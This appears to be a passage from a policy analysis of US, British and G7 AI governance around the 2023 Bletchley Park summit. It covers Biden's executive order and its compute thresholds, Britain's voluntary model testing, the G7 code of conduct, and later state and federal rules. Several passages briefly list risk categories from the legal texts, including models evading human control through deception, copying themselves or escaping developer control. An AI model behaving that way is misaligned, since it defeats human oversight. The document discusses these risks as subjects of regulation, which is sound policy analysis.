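Officials invited the guests before they had settled the text of the order, so the White House is unlikely to have finished it weeks earlier and held it back for the summit. The sequence fits officials having chosen the date first and then worked towards it. This is only modest evidence, since many government documents are still changing in their last week.

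The anonymous official told Politico, in the article that the Tech Oversight Project reprinted, that Harris had asked in June for a timetable. The official also recalled her saying that the White House had "now announced" the order, but the Post reported that the White House first announced it in July. The official may have misremembered the month or combined several conversations. Harris may well have been impatient, but the account is too imprecise to show that she had Bletchley Park in mind from the start.

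Harris also had a diplomatic reason to want the order signed before she left. Brookings, a Washington think tank, argued that America's new domestic policies gave her an opportunity to lead in developing international AI governance at the summit. It contrasted this with privacy, where the United States had no federal law and the European Union's data protection rules became a leading model worldwide. On this view, the order was useful to Harris in negotiations with every government at the summit, not just Britain's.

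At the signing, Biden mentioned neither Sunak nor the summit. He said that Harris was going to the United Kingdom, where she would "highlight how America is setting the standard for AI safety, security, and trust". In June he had looked to Britain to lead. Harris, who introduced him, did mention the summit. She said she would work there with allies to apply existing international rules and, where necessary, build support for new ones.

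British officials had some warning of what the order would contain. Mian told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that his department had "good conversations" with American officials beforehand. But nine days after the order was signed, he said the department was still studying it in detail, so the Americans had probably described it to the British without showing them the full text.

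### The G7 code

Britain helped write the code of conduct, so its publication can't have been a surprise. On 20 May, 18 days before Sunak's announcement, the G7 leaders told their ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process and to discuss generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, "by the end of this year".

Japan set the pace of the process. On 4 August a Japanese government council published a plan under which ministers would receive an interim report in September, as Digital Policy Alert's *G7 action plan for promoting global interoperability between tools for trustworthy AI* records. The ministers met by video for an hour on 7 September to discuss "mid-term results", according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting* (2023). Britain and the United States both took part.

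In the statement they adopted at that meeting, the ministers of the G7 (2023) called a code for AI developers one of the world's most urgent priorities and promised to draft one for their leaders. They set no date for the code, but they wanted a wider framework, with principles for everyone who builds or uses AI, by the end of the year. They didn't mention the British summit, although it was less than two months away.

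The last stage of the G7's work is harder to follow. Table.Media's *G7 agree on code of conduct for AI* (2023), which relied on unnamed government sources, reported that the G7 reached agreement while Volker Wissing, the German digital minister, was visiting Washington and New York to coordinate AI policy with the Americans. The leaders published the code on 30 October, though they could have waited and issued it with the wider framework, which was due in December. They probably chose the date, two days before the summit, deliberately, and they said in their statement that they looked forward to the summit. Sunak was one of the leaders who issued that statement, so he had agreed to the date even if it hurt him.

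The British seem to have planned their summit around the G7. Mian told MPs that the civil servants and ministers who set up the summit had also contributed to the G7 process. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, said that Sunak had chosen to concentrate on existential risk to avoid duplicating work in the G7 and elsewhere, according to ITPro Today. Critics were then attacking the summit's agenda as too narrow, so White had a reason to present the focus as a considered choice. But his account is consistent with the timing, because the G7 process had started first.

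### The American institute

The two British accounts of when the British government learned about the American institute look inconsistent. An unnamed British official told Bloomberg News on 2 November that the Americans had disclosed their plans "months ago", and that the two sides had meant the announcement to coincide with the summit. Six days later Mian told MPs that the United States had "confirmed shortly before the summit that it was going to create a safety institute".

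Both accounts can be true, because governments often discuss a plan long before they commit to it. American officials could have told the British in the summer that they wanted an institute, then confirmed it in October once they had decided where to put it and who would announce it. The wording supports this, since the official spoke of "plans" and Mian of confirmation. Alternatively, the official may have exaggerated. Reporters were asking that day whether Washington had undercut Sunak, and "months ago" was a convenient reply. Mian's account is safer to rely on because he gave it under his own name to a parliamentary committee, although nobody had asked him how much notice Britain received.

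If the official was right, Sunak already knew about the American plan on 26 October, when he promised "the world's first AI Safety Institute". By speaking six days before Raimondo, he made sure that Britain's would be first. He may just have wanted to set out his programme before the summit, as hosts usually do. But if the dates suggest that Washington meant to overshadow Sunak, they also suggest that he may have been trying to get ahead of Washington.

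The governments had apparently not worked out much of the detail. On 8 November, a week after Raimondo announced the American institution, Mian said that his department was "already picking up the conversation" about how it might collaborate with the institution that the Americans "may create". The partnership Raimondo had promised was not formalised until the following year. At the signing of an agreement between the two institutes, she told Donelan that it was "the culmination of that commitment" (*Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*).

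Still, Raimondo showed Britain more deference than her colleagues did. She announced the institute at the summit itself and thanked Donelan and Sunak for bringing everyone together, whereas Harris, in London, listed it among other American initiatives.

### Harris's speech

The White House published Harris's plans on 26 October, the day of Sunak's speech at the Royal Society. She would give "a major policy speech" in London on 1 November and represent the United States at Bletchley Park on 2 November. The trip's stated purpose was to advance the administration's "global leadership" on AI. Downing Street could have known from the announcement, six days ahead, that she would be speaking elsewhere on the summit's opening day.

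The choice of day had an innocent explanation, since Sunak had reserved Thursday for the leaders, which left Harris free on Wednesday. But her staff had picked the venue with press attention in mind.

The background note that Harris's office gave reporters is the best evidence of what it wanted. Bilbassy-Charters circulated the full text at 1:16 p.m. on Wednesday, less than half an hour before Harris began. Some of its sentences had appeared in an article by Stickings the day before, so they were prepared in advance. The note said Harris would "re-assert" American leadership, on the grounds that the United States could bring about global action "in a way that only the United States can". It described her as "rallying the international community to subscribe to the same vision", meaning the administration's own. It also dealt at length with her argument that AI safety should cover present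 harms.

The note does not mention Sunak or his summit, and describes the occasion only as "her time in the United Kingdom". The speech referred to the summit briefly, as Reuters noticed.

Harris's staff wrote the note before the event to explain what she was trying to do, so it deserves more weight than most of what officials said that week. Sunak's complimentary remarks and the American assurances of cooperation were mostly given in response to questions about a quarrel. The note shows that asserting American leadership was a purpose of the speech, not something hostile commentators read into it.

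The language about leadership is weaker evidence that Britain was the target. The Biden administration regularly talked about AI in these terms. In its July fact sheet, which praised Britain's leadership in hosting the summit, it also said that it wanted to "help America lead the way in responsible innovation". The word "re-assert" suggests that somebody had cast doubt on American leadership, but the European Union, with its AI Act nearly finished, was at least as likely a rival as Britain, which had no such law in prospect.

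One of Harris's announcements in London suggests that she wanted an audience more than a contest with Sunak. The White House noted that day that she had presented draft guidance on how American federal agencies should use AI, which the administration had promised in July to release "soon". This was a domestic matter, and a press release in Washington would have served the agencies just as well. Either the guidance happened to be ready that week or somebody saved it for the trip.

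On Thursday Harris's office sent a second note, which Green passed on to other reporters. According to it, Harris would point to American leadership on AI at the summit, with the G7 code among her examples. The United States had helped write the code, but so had Britain, and Japan had chaired the work and largely set its timetable. Washington was claiming credit for joint work in front of several of the governments that had contributed to it.

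### Reports of a snub, and how much the two governments talked

Accounts of the week tend to conflate the complaint that foreign leaders had snubbed Sunak by staying away with the complaint that Harris would overshadow him by coming and giving her own speech. Downing Street's denial of a snub on Monday 30 October, which the Jersey Evening Post's *Kamala Harris arrives in the UK ahead of AI safety summit* (2023) also reported, concerned only the absences, so it is not evidence of whether Washington had chosen its dates considerately.

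Downing Street responded to the other complaint on Wednesday. It called Harris's visit "great", and a source there was "V pleased we have such a strong cast list" of diplomats and business people in Britain talking about AI, according to The Independent. Other British officials told Reuters that they wanted more voices in the debate. Like Sunak's own praise, these remarks are weak evidence of whether the announcements were timed with Britain or against it.

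Clifford's evidence is more useful. He told MPs that in the run-up to the summit his team had "close engagement" with the White House and the Commerce Department, "weekly, then daily". He had joined the technology department only ten weeks before the hearing, so he could speak first-hand about September and October but not about the summer. An anonymous American official told Bloomberg News that the administration had worked very closely with Britain on both the summit and the American announcements.

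Harris's office also helped to make sure that the British invited civil society leaders, an anonymous source said in the article carried by ITPro Today. Those expected included Alexandra Reeve Givens, who ran the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, and Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office. This help with the guest list makes it unlikely that the White House simply wanted to damage the summit.

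With contact this frequent, it is unlikely that the order or the speech took the British by surprise. But Clifford did not tell MPs what the two sides had said about dates, and neither he nor Mian said that the Americans had rescheduled anything at Britain's request. Harris's closed-door event at the embassy on Wednesday suggests that the two governments did not coordinate everything. If they had planned that day together, they would probably have avoided inviting the same people to two events at the same time.

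Neither Raimondo's remark at the signing in 2024 nor Sunak's thanks to Biden on a podcast in 2026 explains how the dates were chosen. The British may have asked Harris to speak on another day and been refused, or they may have accepted her speech in London so that a vice president would attend the summit. The second seems more likely, since Sunak needed senior American support and few other leaders of large countries were coming.

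## Binding rules: the US executive order and Britain's decision not to legislate

Whether authority over AI moved to Washington that week depends on what Biden's executive order could make companies do. The order had more substance than the Bletchley Declaration, as critics of the summit said, but nearly all of its 36 pages consisted of instructions to federal agencies. The duties on AI developers took up about a page and consisted of reporting requirements.

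### What developers had to report

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government survey companies in industries that matter to national defence. The Commerce Department treated the reports as such a survey. When it later proposed a permanent reporting requirement, it planned to add the rule to its existing regulations on industrial surveys, according to its Bureau of Industry and Security.

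In the full text of the order, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing the most powerful models or intended to. They had to tell the government about:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the training from sophisticated attackers
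- who owned and held the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and how they guarded them against theft
- the results of red-teaming, which means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it behave harmfully, and what they had done about any weaknesses

NIST, the standards agency, had 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to hand over test results on certain dangers only if they had run such tests. These dangers included help with biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities, and a model's ability to copy itself.

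The order called the models it covered "dual-use foundation models". Such a model learns from broad data, usually without labels written by people, and is useful in many contexts. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Models met the definition even if developers added safeguards to the versions they sold.

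### The compute thresholds

That definition is hard to apply in advance, because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it exists. Companies do know roughly how much computation they will use to train it, so Biden applied the reporting duty to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The commerce secretary could change this compute threshold.

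There is a simple way to estimate where a model falls. Language models read text in word-pieces, also called tokens. Processing one word-piece takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Training therefore takes roughly six operations per parameter per word-piece:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × word-pieces

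Training a model with one trillion parameters (10^12) on 15 trillion word-pieces of text (1.5 × 10^13) would take about 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the reporting threshold. With 17 trillion word-pieces, the total would be 1.02 × 10^26, and the developer would have had to report the model.

Outside researchers estimated that OpenAI had used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, the best-known model of 2023. That is a fifth of the threshold, so the order probably covered no model on sale when Biden signed it; he was aiming at the next generation. Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, told MPs that GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and that he expected companies to release models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times as much investment. If computation grew in proportion to spending, even a tenfold increase would have taken a model past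 the 10^26 threshold.

For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, Biden set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23. A model with 10 billion parameters would reach it after training on about 1.7 trillion units of data. He probably chose the lower figure because a fairly small model that specialises in biology could still help someone design a pathogen.

He also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The rule covered clusters whose machines were in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second, and could together perform 10^20 operations a second in theory, roughly the capacity of 100,000 of the best AI chips then on sale. At that speed, a cluster could reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or under 12 days. Real training runs achieve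 well below the theoretical maximum, so a month would be more realistic. This second duty helped the government check compliance with the first, since officials who knew where the big clusters were could ask what their owners were training.

The amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models each year unless somebody lowers it. A company could also stop a training run just below the threshold. But the threshold spared small companies almost entirely. In September 2024 the Commerce Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies would meet the criteria, according to *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

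### Reporting, not approval

Under the order, a company could release a powerful model without the government's approval, though people often describe the order as requiring it. Biden set no safety standard for models to meet and gave no official the power to stop a release. The order itself would not have stopped a company from selling a model after reporting alarming test results.

Biden may have started the misunderstanding. At the signing ceremony he said he would make companies "prove that their most powerful systems are safe before allowing them to be used", stressing the word "prove". He then explained that companies would have to tell the government about their large systems and share "rigorous independent test results". This was closer to the order he was about to sign, although the order did not require independent tests either.

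If Washington had been licensing models, British companies and regulators would have had to accept American decisions about which ones reached the market. The reporting duty instead gave American officials information that British officials could get only by asking, which was a real advantage but a much smaller one than the power to block a model's release.

### The instructions to agencies

Most of the order dealt with harms that AI was already causing or might soon cause in ordinary life. Biden gave agencies dozens of deadlines, most within a year. The table shows some of the main ones.

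| Deadline | Some of the tasks |
|---|---|
| 90 days (28 January 2024) | Require reports from developers and cluster owners; propose that cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models |
| 150 days (28 March 2024) | Issue guidance on how federal agencies use AI |
| 180 days (27 April 2024) | Report on AI's effects on the labour market; publish principles for employers; issue guidance on discrimination in the screening of tenants |
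| 270 days (26 July 2024) | Publish NIST's guidelines on safe development and red-teaming |
| 365 days (29 October 2024) | Report on AI in criminal justice; issue guidance on discrimination in hiring by federal contractors; publish guidelines on a technique for protecting personal data |

On civil rights, the attorney general had to examine AI in sentencing, parole, police surveillance and crime prediction. On privacy, the White House budget office had to look at the personal information that agencies buy from data brokers. The labour secretary had to remind employers that they must pay people for all the hours they work, even if an AI system monitors them.

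The order's most practical instructions covered the government's own use of AI. Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days of the budget office's guidance. When agencies used AI in ways that affected people's rights or safety, they had to follow minimum safeguards, such as checking for discrimination and letting people appeal to a human. Biden discouraged agencies from banning generative AI outright.

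Biden had less power over independent regulators, which Congress has placed partly outside the president's control. The order's definition of "agency" excluded them, so he only "encouraged" the Federal Trade Commission, the Federal Communications Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to use their powers over AI.

### Britain's voluntary alternative

In his speech of 26 October, Sunak promised not to "rush to regulate" and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He wanted the government to learn how to test frontier models first. The testing agreement he announced at the end of the summit followed from that aim.

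Clifford described the terms of the testing agreement on 8 November, when he and Mian gave evidence to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's inquiry *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). The nine developers agreed with the G7 countries, Singapore, South Korea and Australia that governments would help to test the next generation of models for extreme risks before release. Clifford said companies should not do this alone because they lacked the secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that some tests need, and because competition would push them to cut testing short. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious rival, and he doubted it could wait that long again.

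Britain was already negotiating access with three leading companies but had not asked them for the model weights. Clifford held that governments should test a model in the form the public would get it. They would use a chatbot if the company was selling a chatbot, or the whole model if the company was going to publish it for anyone to modify. The companies had agreed not to record what British testers typed, so that the questions could not be used to train a later model.

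The agreement had no legal force, but in it companies promised Britain and its partners that officials could examine their models. Biden's reporting duty required companies only to describe their own tests. A government that doubts a company's account of its product would prefer to examine the model itself, provided the company keeps its word. Even the American institute later tested models under agreements with developers, because the order gave it no right to demand access.

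The contrast between American rules and British promises is too simple, because the order's compulsory reporting duty was rather limited and the voluntary testing agreement provided for closer scrutiny.

### Greg Clark's challenge

Clark, a Conservative former business secretary who chaired the committee, accepted that the work on frontier models was valuable, but his complaint was about AI that people were already using. The Americans were writing rules for it, the European Union was finishing its AI Act, and Britain was "very much behind", he told Mian.

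Clark cited the draft guidance that Harris had presented in London a week earlier. It would require every American agency to appoint a chief AI officer and to control particular uses of AI, such as matching faces, deciding immigration cases and screening tenants. Mian replied that Britain had a scheme under which public bodies publish details of the algorithms they use. Clark pointed out that the scheme was voluntary, that it had produced only six reports in more than a year, and that the government had left it out of its White Paper on AI regulation.

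The committee had recommended a narrowly focused AI bill. The day before the hearing, the government left it out of the King's Speech, which sets out each year's planned legislation. Clark expected that speech to be the last before a general election and thought Parliament might not be able to legislate until 2025.

Mian replied that Britain did not need an AI bill because the government had no evidence that existing regulators lacked powers. The data protection regulator had explained how its rules applied to AI and had taken at least two significant enforcement actions. The competition regulator was studying the market for large models, and the medicines regulator was working on AI in healthcare. Ministers would reconsider if any regulator reported a gap in its powers.

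Clark tested this by asking which regulator would stop deepfakes, fabricated but realistic recordings of real people, from disrupting the coming election. Mian named the Electoral Commission. When Clark asked whether it had the powers it needed, Mian did not know, and said the government would deal with the question in its response to the consultation on the White Paper. Clark then argued that Parliament had set up all these regulators before the recent advances in AI, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if none of them needed any change to its powers.

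Mian answered that the law was already changing, since Parliament had passed the Online Safety Act a couple of weeks earlier and was considering bills on digital markets and data protection. Clark took this as proof that regulators' powers did need updating, because if the communications and competition regulators needed new powers, others probably did too.

Clifford defended the government more effectively. Outside the most capable general-purpose models, he said, AI mostly makes familiar harms easier and more common. A faked photograph of a politician is the same offence whether someone makes it with editing software or with AI. Regulators might need more staff and skills, but not necessarily new laws. On the most capable general-purpose models, he and Mian argued that Britain was ahead because its taskforce had been hiring experts and negotiating access for months. Clark conceded that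 regulators might have the powers they needed, but said it was "worth checking that rather than assuming it".

Clark was right about that, and Mian's answer on the Electoral Commission showed that his department had not finished checking. But Clark made the American order sound stricter than it was. He spoke of directions to regulators, but Biden could only encourage the independent ones, the closest American counterparts of the British regulators under discussion. Many of the rules Clark admired applied to the government's own use of AI, and Britain could have adopted similar rules for its departments without an act of Parliament.

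Clifford exaggerated in the other direction when he told MPs that the order and the European AI Act tried to anticipate everything that might go wrong, down to the two-person company. The order's reporting duty had a threshold of 10^26 computing operations, and no two-person company was going to spend enough to reach it. The duty fell on much the same giant companies that Sunak invited to his testing session. Biden's other measures could affect small firms indirectly, for instance if they sold AI to the government.

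### What agencies carried out

The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden’s Landmark Executive Order* (2024), published on 29 January, reported that agencies had completed every task due within 90 days of the order. The Commerce Department had begun to compel reports from developers and had proposed a rule requiring cloud companies to tell it when foreign customers trained the most powerful models.

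By the order's first anniversary, the administration said it had completed more than a hundred actions, all on schedule. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that companies had told the Commerce Department about their red-team tests, training plans and large computing clusters. It also reported that the government had hired over 250 AI specialists, the budget office had imposed safeguards on agencies' use of AI, and the labour and housing departments had issued their guidance.

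The White House was assessing its own work six days before a presidential election, and many of the actions were reports, plans or advice. Finishing them on time shows that the agencies took the order seriously, but not that it made anyone safer. Still, the US government did receive reports from developers, and Britain had no law requiring such reports.

The Commerce Department started with a compulsory survey of selected companies in January 2024. That September, it tried to make the arrangement permanent with a proposed rule. Companies would notify the department when they were training a model above the threshold or planned to within six months. They would have 30 days to answer its questions and would then report every quarter. A company that stopped such work would have to keep confirming this for seven more quarters.

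The department took comments until 11 October 2024. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in mid-November. This delay made the reporting duty easier to abolish. If Biden's officials had finished the rule, their successors would normally have needed a formal process to repeal it. Without a final rule, the duty depended on the president's instruction.

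### The revocation

Donald Trump withdrew that instruction within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025, just under a year after the compulsory reports began. He revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). In his opening statement of reasons, he attacked diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but did not mention AI.

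Some of the rules on the government's own use of AI survived the review that followed the revocation. In April 2025 the budget office replaced Biden's guidance but kept both the chief AI officers that Clark had held up as an example, and minimum safeguards for the most consequential uses of AI.

Thornhill of the Financial Times had predicted that the order would matter far more than the Bletchley Declaration. He was plainly right for a year. After that, the comparison became harder, because federal law no longer required developers to report their tests and the declaration had never required anything.

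### The threshold in California

Biden's figure of 10^26 remained in use after his order ended because state legislators had adopted it. California first used it in SB 1047, a 2024 bill covering models that had also cost more than $100 million to train, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill and asked a group of experts for advice. He signed a milder bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), his office presented it as a way to build public trust without holding back innovation. Assembly staff had described an earlier version of SB 53 as "much narrower" than SB 1047 and very light-touch.

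The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties fall on frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. About every three months, they must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. All frontier-model developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger.

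The legislators defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The ways a model might do this closely match those in Biden's executive order: giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision, and escaping its developer's control.

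California also counts any computation a developer uses to refine a model after its original training. If the developer of the trillion-parameter model above used another 1.5 × 10^25 operations to refine it, the total would rise from 9 × 10^25 to 1.05 × 10^26, and the model would come under the law.

Like Biden, the legislators did not require approval before release. But California's law goes further than his order by requiring companies to publish much of the information instead of giving it only to officials. The legislators also addressed Sunak's choice not to legislate. They found that the main developers already published safety plans voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail, so they concluded that reporting had to be mandatory.

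New York's RAISE Act took a similar approach. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* compared it with an earlier draft of SB 53. State laws like these can have national effects because most leading American developers are based in California and none would want to give up customers there or in New York.

On 11 December 2025 Trump issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), that called for a single national policy and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order threatened California most, because the state had passed more AI regulations than any other since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). But overturning a state law takes an act of Congress or a successful legal challenge,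 so the order by itself left California's SB 53 in force.

### Washington's return to voluntary testing

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed another order on AI, this time because of fears that advanced models could carry out devastating cyberattacks. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) treated it as a sharp change of direction for a government that had opposed most AI regulation.

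The legal change was smaller than the change in tone. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) required officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), and Trump had put off signing a stronger version two weeks before. He also added that nothing in the relevant section authorised a mandatory scheme.

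Trump did not revive Biden's compute threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that officials would instead identify a "covered frontier model" through a classified process that tests its abilities in cyberattack and defence. This comes closer to measuring the danger than counting operations does, but outsiders cannot check the test, and a developer may not know whether a model qualifies until it is nearly finished.

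Ten days after the signing, Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reported that the administration was relying on developers' cooperation instead of safety requirements, and focusing on national security rather than AI safety more broadly. An official later said the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

The result looks much like what Sunak announced at Bletchley Park. Under both arrangements, developers volunteer their models before release so that governments can test them for threats to national security. The American version covers a narrower set of dangers and involves one government instead of a group. Nothing suggests that Trump's officials were copying Britain, and two governments that wanted to avoid regulation could easily have arrived at the same idea separately. Still, Washington was using a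 voluntary approach less than three years after Biden had seemed to outdo Sunak's.

### Britain since the summit

Sunak never introduced an AI bill. His government responded to the White Paper consultation in February 2024 and kept its plan to rely on existing regulators, though it accepted that every country would need legislation once the risks were better understood.

He lost the general election that July to the Labour Party, which had promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In its first King's Speech, the new government said it would seek to establish suitable legislation, but its list of bills included none on AI. Parliament appears to have passed no such law by late 2026, though it has legislated on related subjects such as data. British access to frontier models before release still depends on the companies' consent.

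Labour promised binding rules but has also been slow to write them in government, which suggests that Sunak's caution was not simply a Conservative preference. Britain has reason to hesitate because most of the companies are American. If it acted alone in imposing legal duties on them, they might release their models in Britain later than elsewhere, or the government might find itself in a dispute with Washington.

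The European Union did legislate, and its AI Act became law in 2024. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The trillion-parameter model that would have escaped his order is at nine times the European threshold. Axios reported in June 2026 that the EU had delayed enforcing key provisions after complaints from industry.

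In late 2026, a developer's main legal duties concerning frontier models come from the EU and from American states, above all California. Neither the White House nor the British government requires developers to submit models for testing. Sunak failed to make Britain the home of AI regulation, as he had hoped to do in June 2023, but Biden's order was not the reason.

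## The G7 code of conduct that Britain helped to write

The G7 code of conduct was voluntary, as was Sunak's testing agreement, so it could not take legal authority away from Britain. But it gave AI developers another set of promises in the same week as the summit, backed by seven governments and the European Union. Britain was one of the seven, so if the code drew attention or influence away from Bletchley Park, British officials were partly responsible.

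### What the code asks of developers

The G7's eight-page *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* addressed organisations that build the most advanced AI systems. It was aimed mainly at companies, but universities, civil society groups and public bodies could endorse it too.

The guiding principles that the leaders published with the code are easy to confuse with it because both texts have 11 sections, and the first of the *AI guiding principles* (2023) sets out much the same testing as the code's first action, in nearly the same words. The code adds practical detail, such as a list of dangers to test for. The European Commission described the principles as guidance for organisations that develop or use advanced AI, and the code as guidance for developers.

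The code's 11 actions fall into seven groups:

- Testing before and after release (actions 1 and 2). Developers should look for risks throughout a system's life, and particularly before they release it, using their own staff and independent outsiders. Afterwards they should watch for misuse and encourage people to report weaknesses, for instance by offering prizes.
- Public reporting and information sharing (3 and 4). They should publish a report on every significant new release, covering what the system can and cannot do and the results of red-teaming. They should also share information about dangerous capabilities with other developers and with governments.
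- Governance and security (5 and 6). They should publish their policies for managing risk, train staff to follow them, and protect model weights from thieves, including their own employees.
- Labelling AI-made content (7). Where the technology allows, they should use watermarks or similar techniques so that people can recognise what a system has produced.
- Research priorities (8 and 9). They should invest in research on safety and on social harms, and build systems that help with problems such as climate change and disease.
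- Technical standards (10). They should help to develop international standards and use them where appropriate.
- Data protection (11). They should manage training data to limit bias, and respect privacy and copyright.

The first action describes the dangers in the most detail. Developers should consider whether a system could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks, interfere with critical infrastructure, or copy itself. The list also includes discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy, and ends with the risk of a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city".

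The code had no legal force. Unlike Biden's executive order, it also had no compute threshold, so each organisation could decide for itself whether its systems were among "the most advanced". Many of the actions applied only "as appropriate" or "where technically feasible". The leaders included one unqualified prohibition, against systems that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety, but they didn't say who would judge which systems fell under it.

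No one monitored compliance with the code in 2023. The G7 leaders promised to work on ways to monitor it with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies that does much of the G7's technical work on AI.

### Whether the code competed with the summit

As Mian told MPs, the same ministers and civil servants worked on the code and the summit, so the G7 process was hardly a rival project conducted without Britain's knowledge. Duplication was still possible, since the same officials can easily write two documents with similar content.

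The G7 consisted of close allies, whereas the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration included China. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that bringing China to the table was "a huge step forward", but admitted that the organisers had to keep the declaration "relatively high-level". Seven allies could agree on how a company should guard its model weights far more easily than a group that included both the United States and China.

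Sunak used both kinds of group. China took part in the ministers' talks on the scientific report, but the testing agreement came out of what Clifford called the "G7-plus-plus track", made up of the G7 countries and three others. Britain started from the G7's membership, instead of trying to replace it, for the part of the summit that required the most from companies.

The code and the declaration also had different audiences. Governments made the declaration to one another, and it left companies with little to do, while the code set out a long list of tasks for them.

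### Britain's own advice to companies

The closest British equivalent of the code was a paper on safety processes for frontier AI, rather than the declaration. The government published the paper on 27 October, three days before the code, and set out nine practices that developers could adopt. Ministers had also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the summit, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others did so.

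Eight of the nine British practices have a close counterpart in the code: red-teaming, public reporting, security for model weights, ways to report vulnerabilities, labels for AI-made content, research on risks, monitoring for misuse, and controls on training data. The code goes further on technical standards, copyright and the use of AI for global problems, none of which was a separate item in the British paper.

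Developers could follow both British and G7 advice on testing by red-teaming their models. British officials advised them to test for dangerous capabilities before release and at several other stages, and the G7 leaders asked for testing "at several checkpoints", particularly before release. OpenAI was already doing this, and the policy it wrote for the summit described its use of outside experts to red-team its models. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), its first report under the G7 code, describes a later case in which more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, tried to make its GPT-4o model misbehave in the months before its launch. The report also links to the policy OpenAI wrote for Bletchley Park.

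The code left out one British practice, "responsible capability scaling". A company that follows it decides in advance which dangerous abilities would require stronger safeguards, and commits to pausing if a model develops those abilities before the safeguards are in place. Anthropic had published such a policy in September 2023. The G7 leaders asked for a "risk-based approach", which is much vaguer because it doesn't commit a company to stopping at any particular point.

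Britain and the G7 duplicated each other's advice, but this probably put very little burden on companies. The G7 code was a stronger candidate than the British paper to become the world's standard reference because more governments had agreed to it. But the British paper contained the more demanding idea, and that idea survived. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) later found 12 published company frameworks to assess.

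### How Japan and the European Union saw it

On the day the code was published, Japan's deputy chief cabinet secretary, Hideki Murai, called the guidelines a "great achievement" for Japan as chair of the G7, according to Arab News Japan's *G-7 draws up guiding principles for AI developers* (2023). Japan planned to base its domestic guidelines on the international ones that the G7 was due to complete by the end of the year.

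The European Commission presented the code as an international complement to the EU's unfinished AI Act. Von der Leyen urged developers to sign up quickly. A voluntary code was useful to the Commission because it was available immediately and could reach companies and countries outside the EU's jurisdiction.

The start-up Inflection AI had joined other American companies in making voluntary commitments to the White House in July. In *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, it supported the code because the code built on those commitments and would apply them outside the United States.

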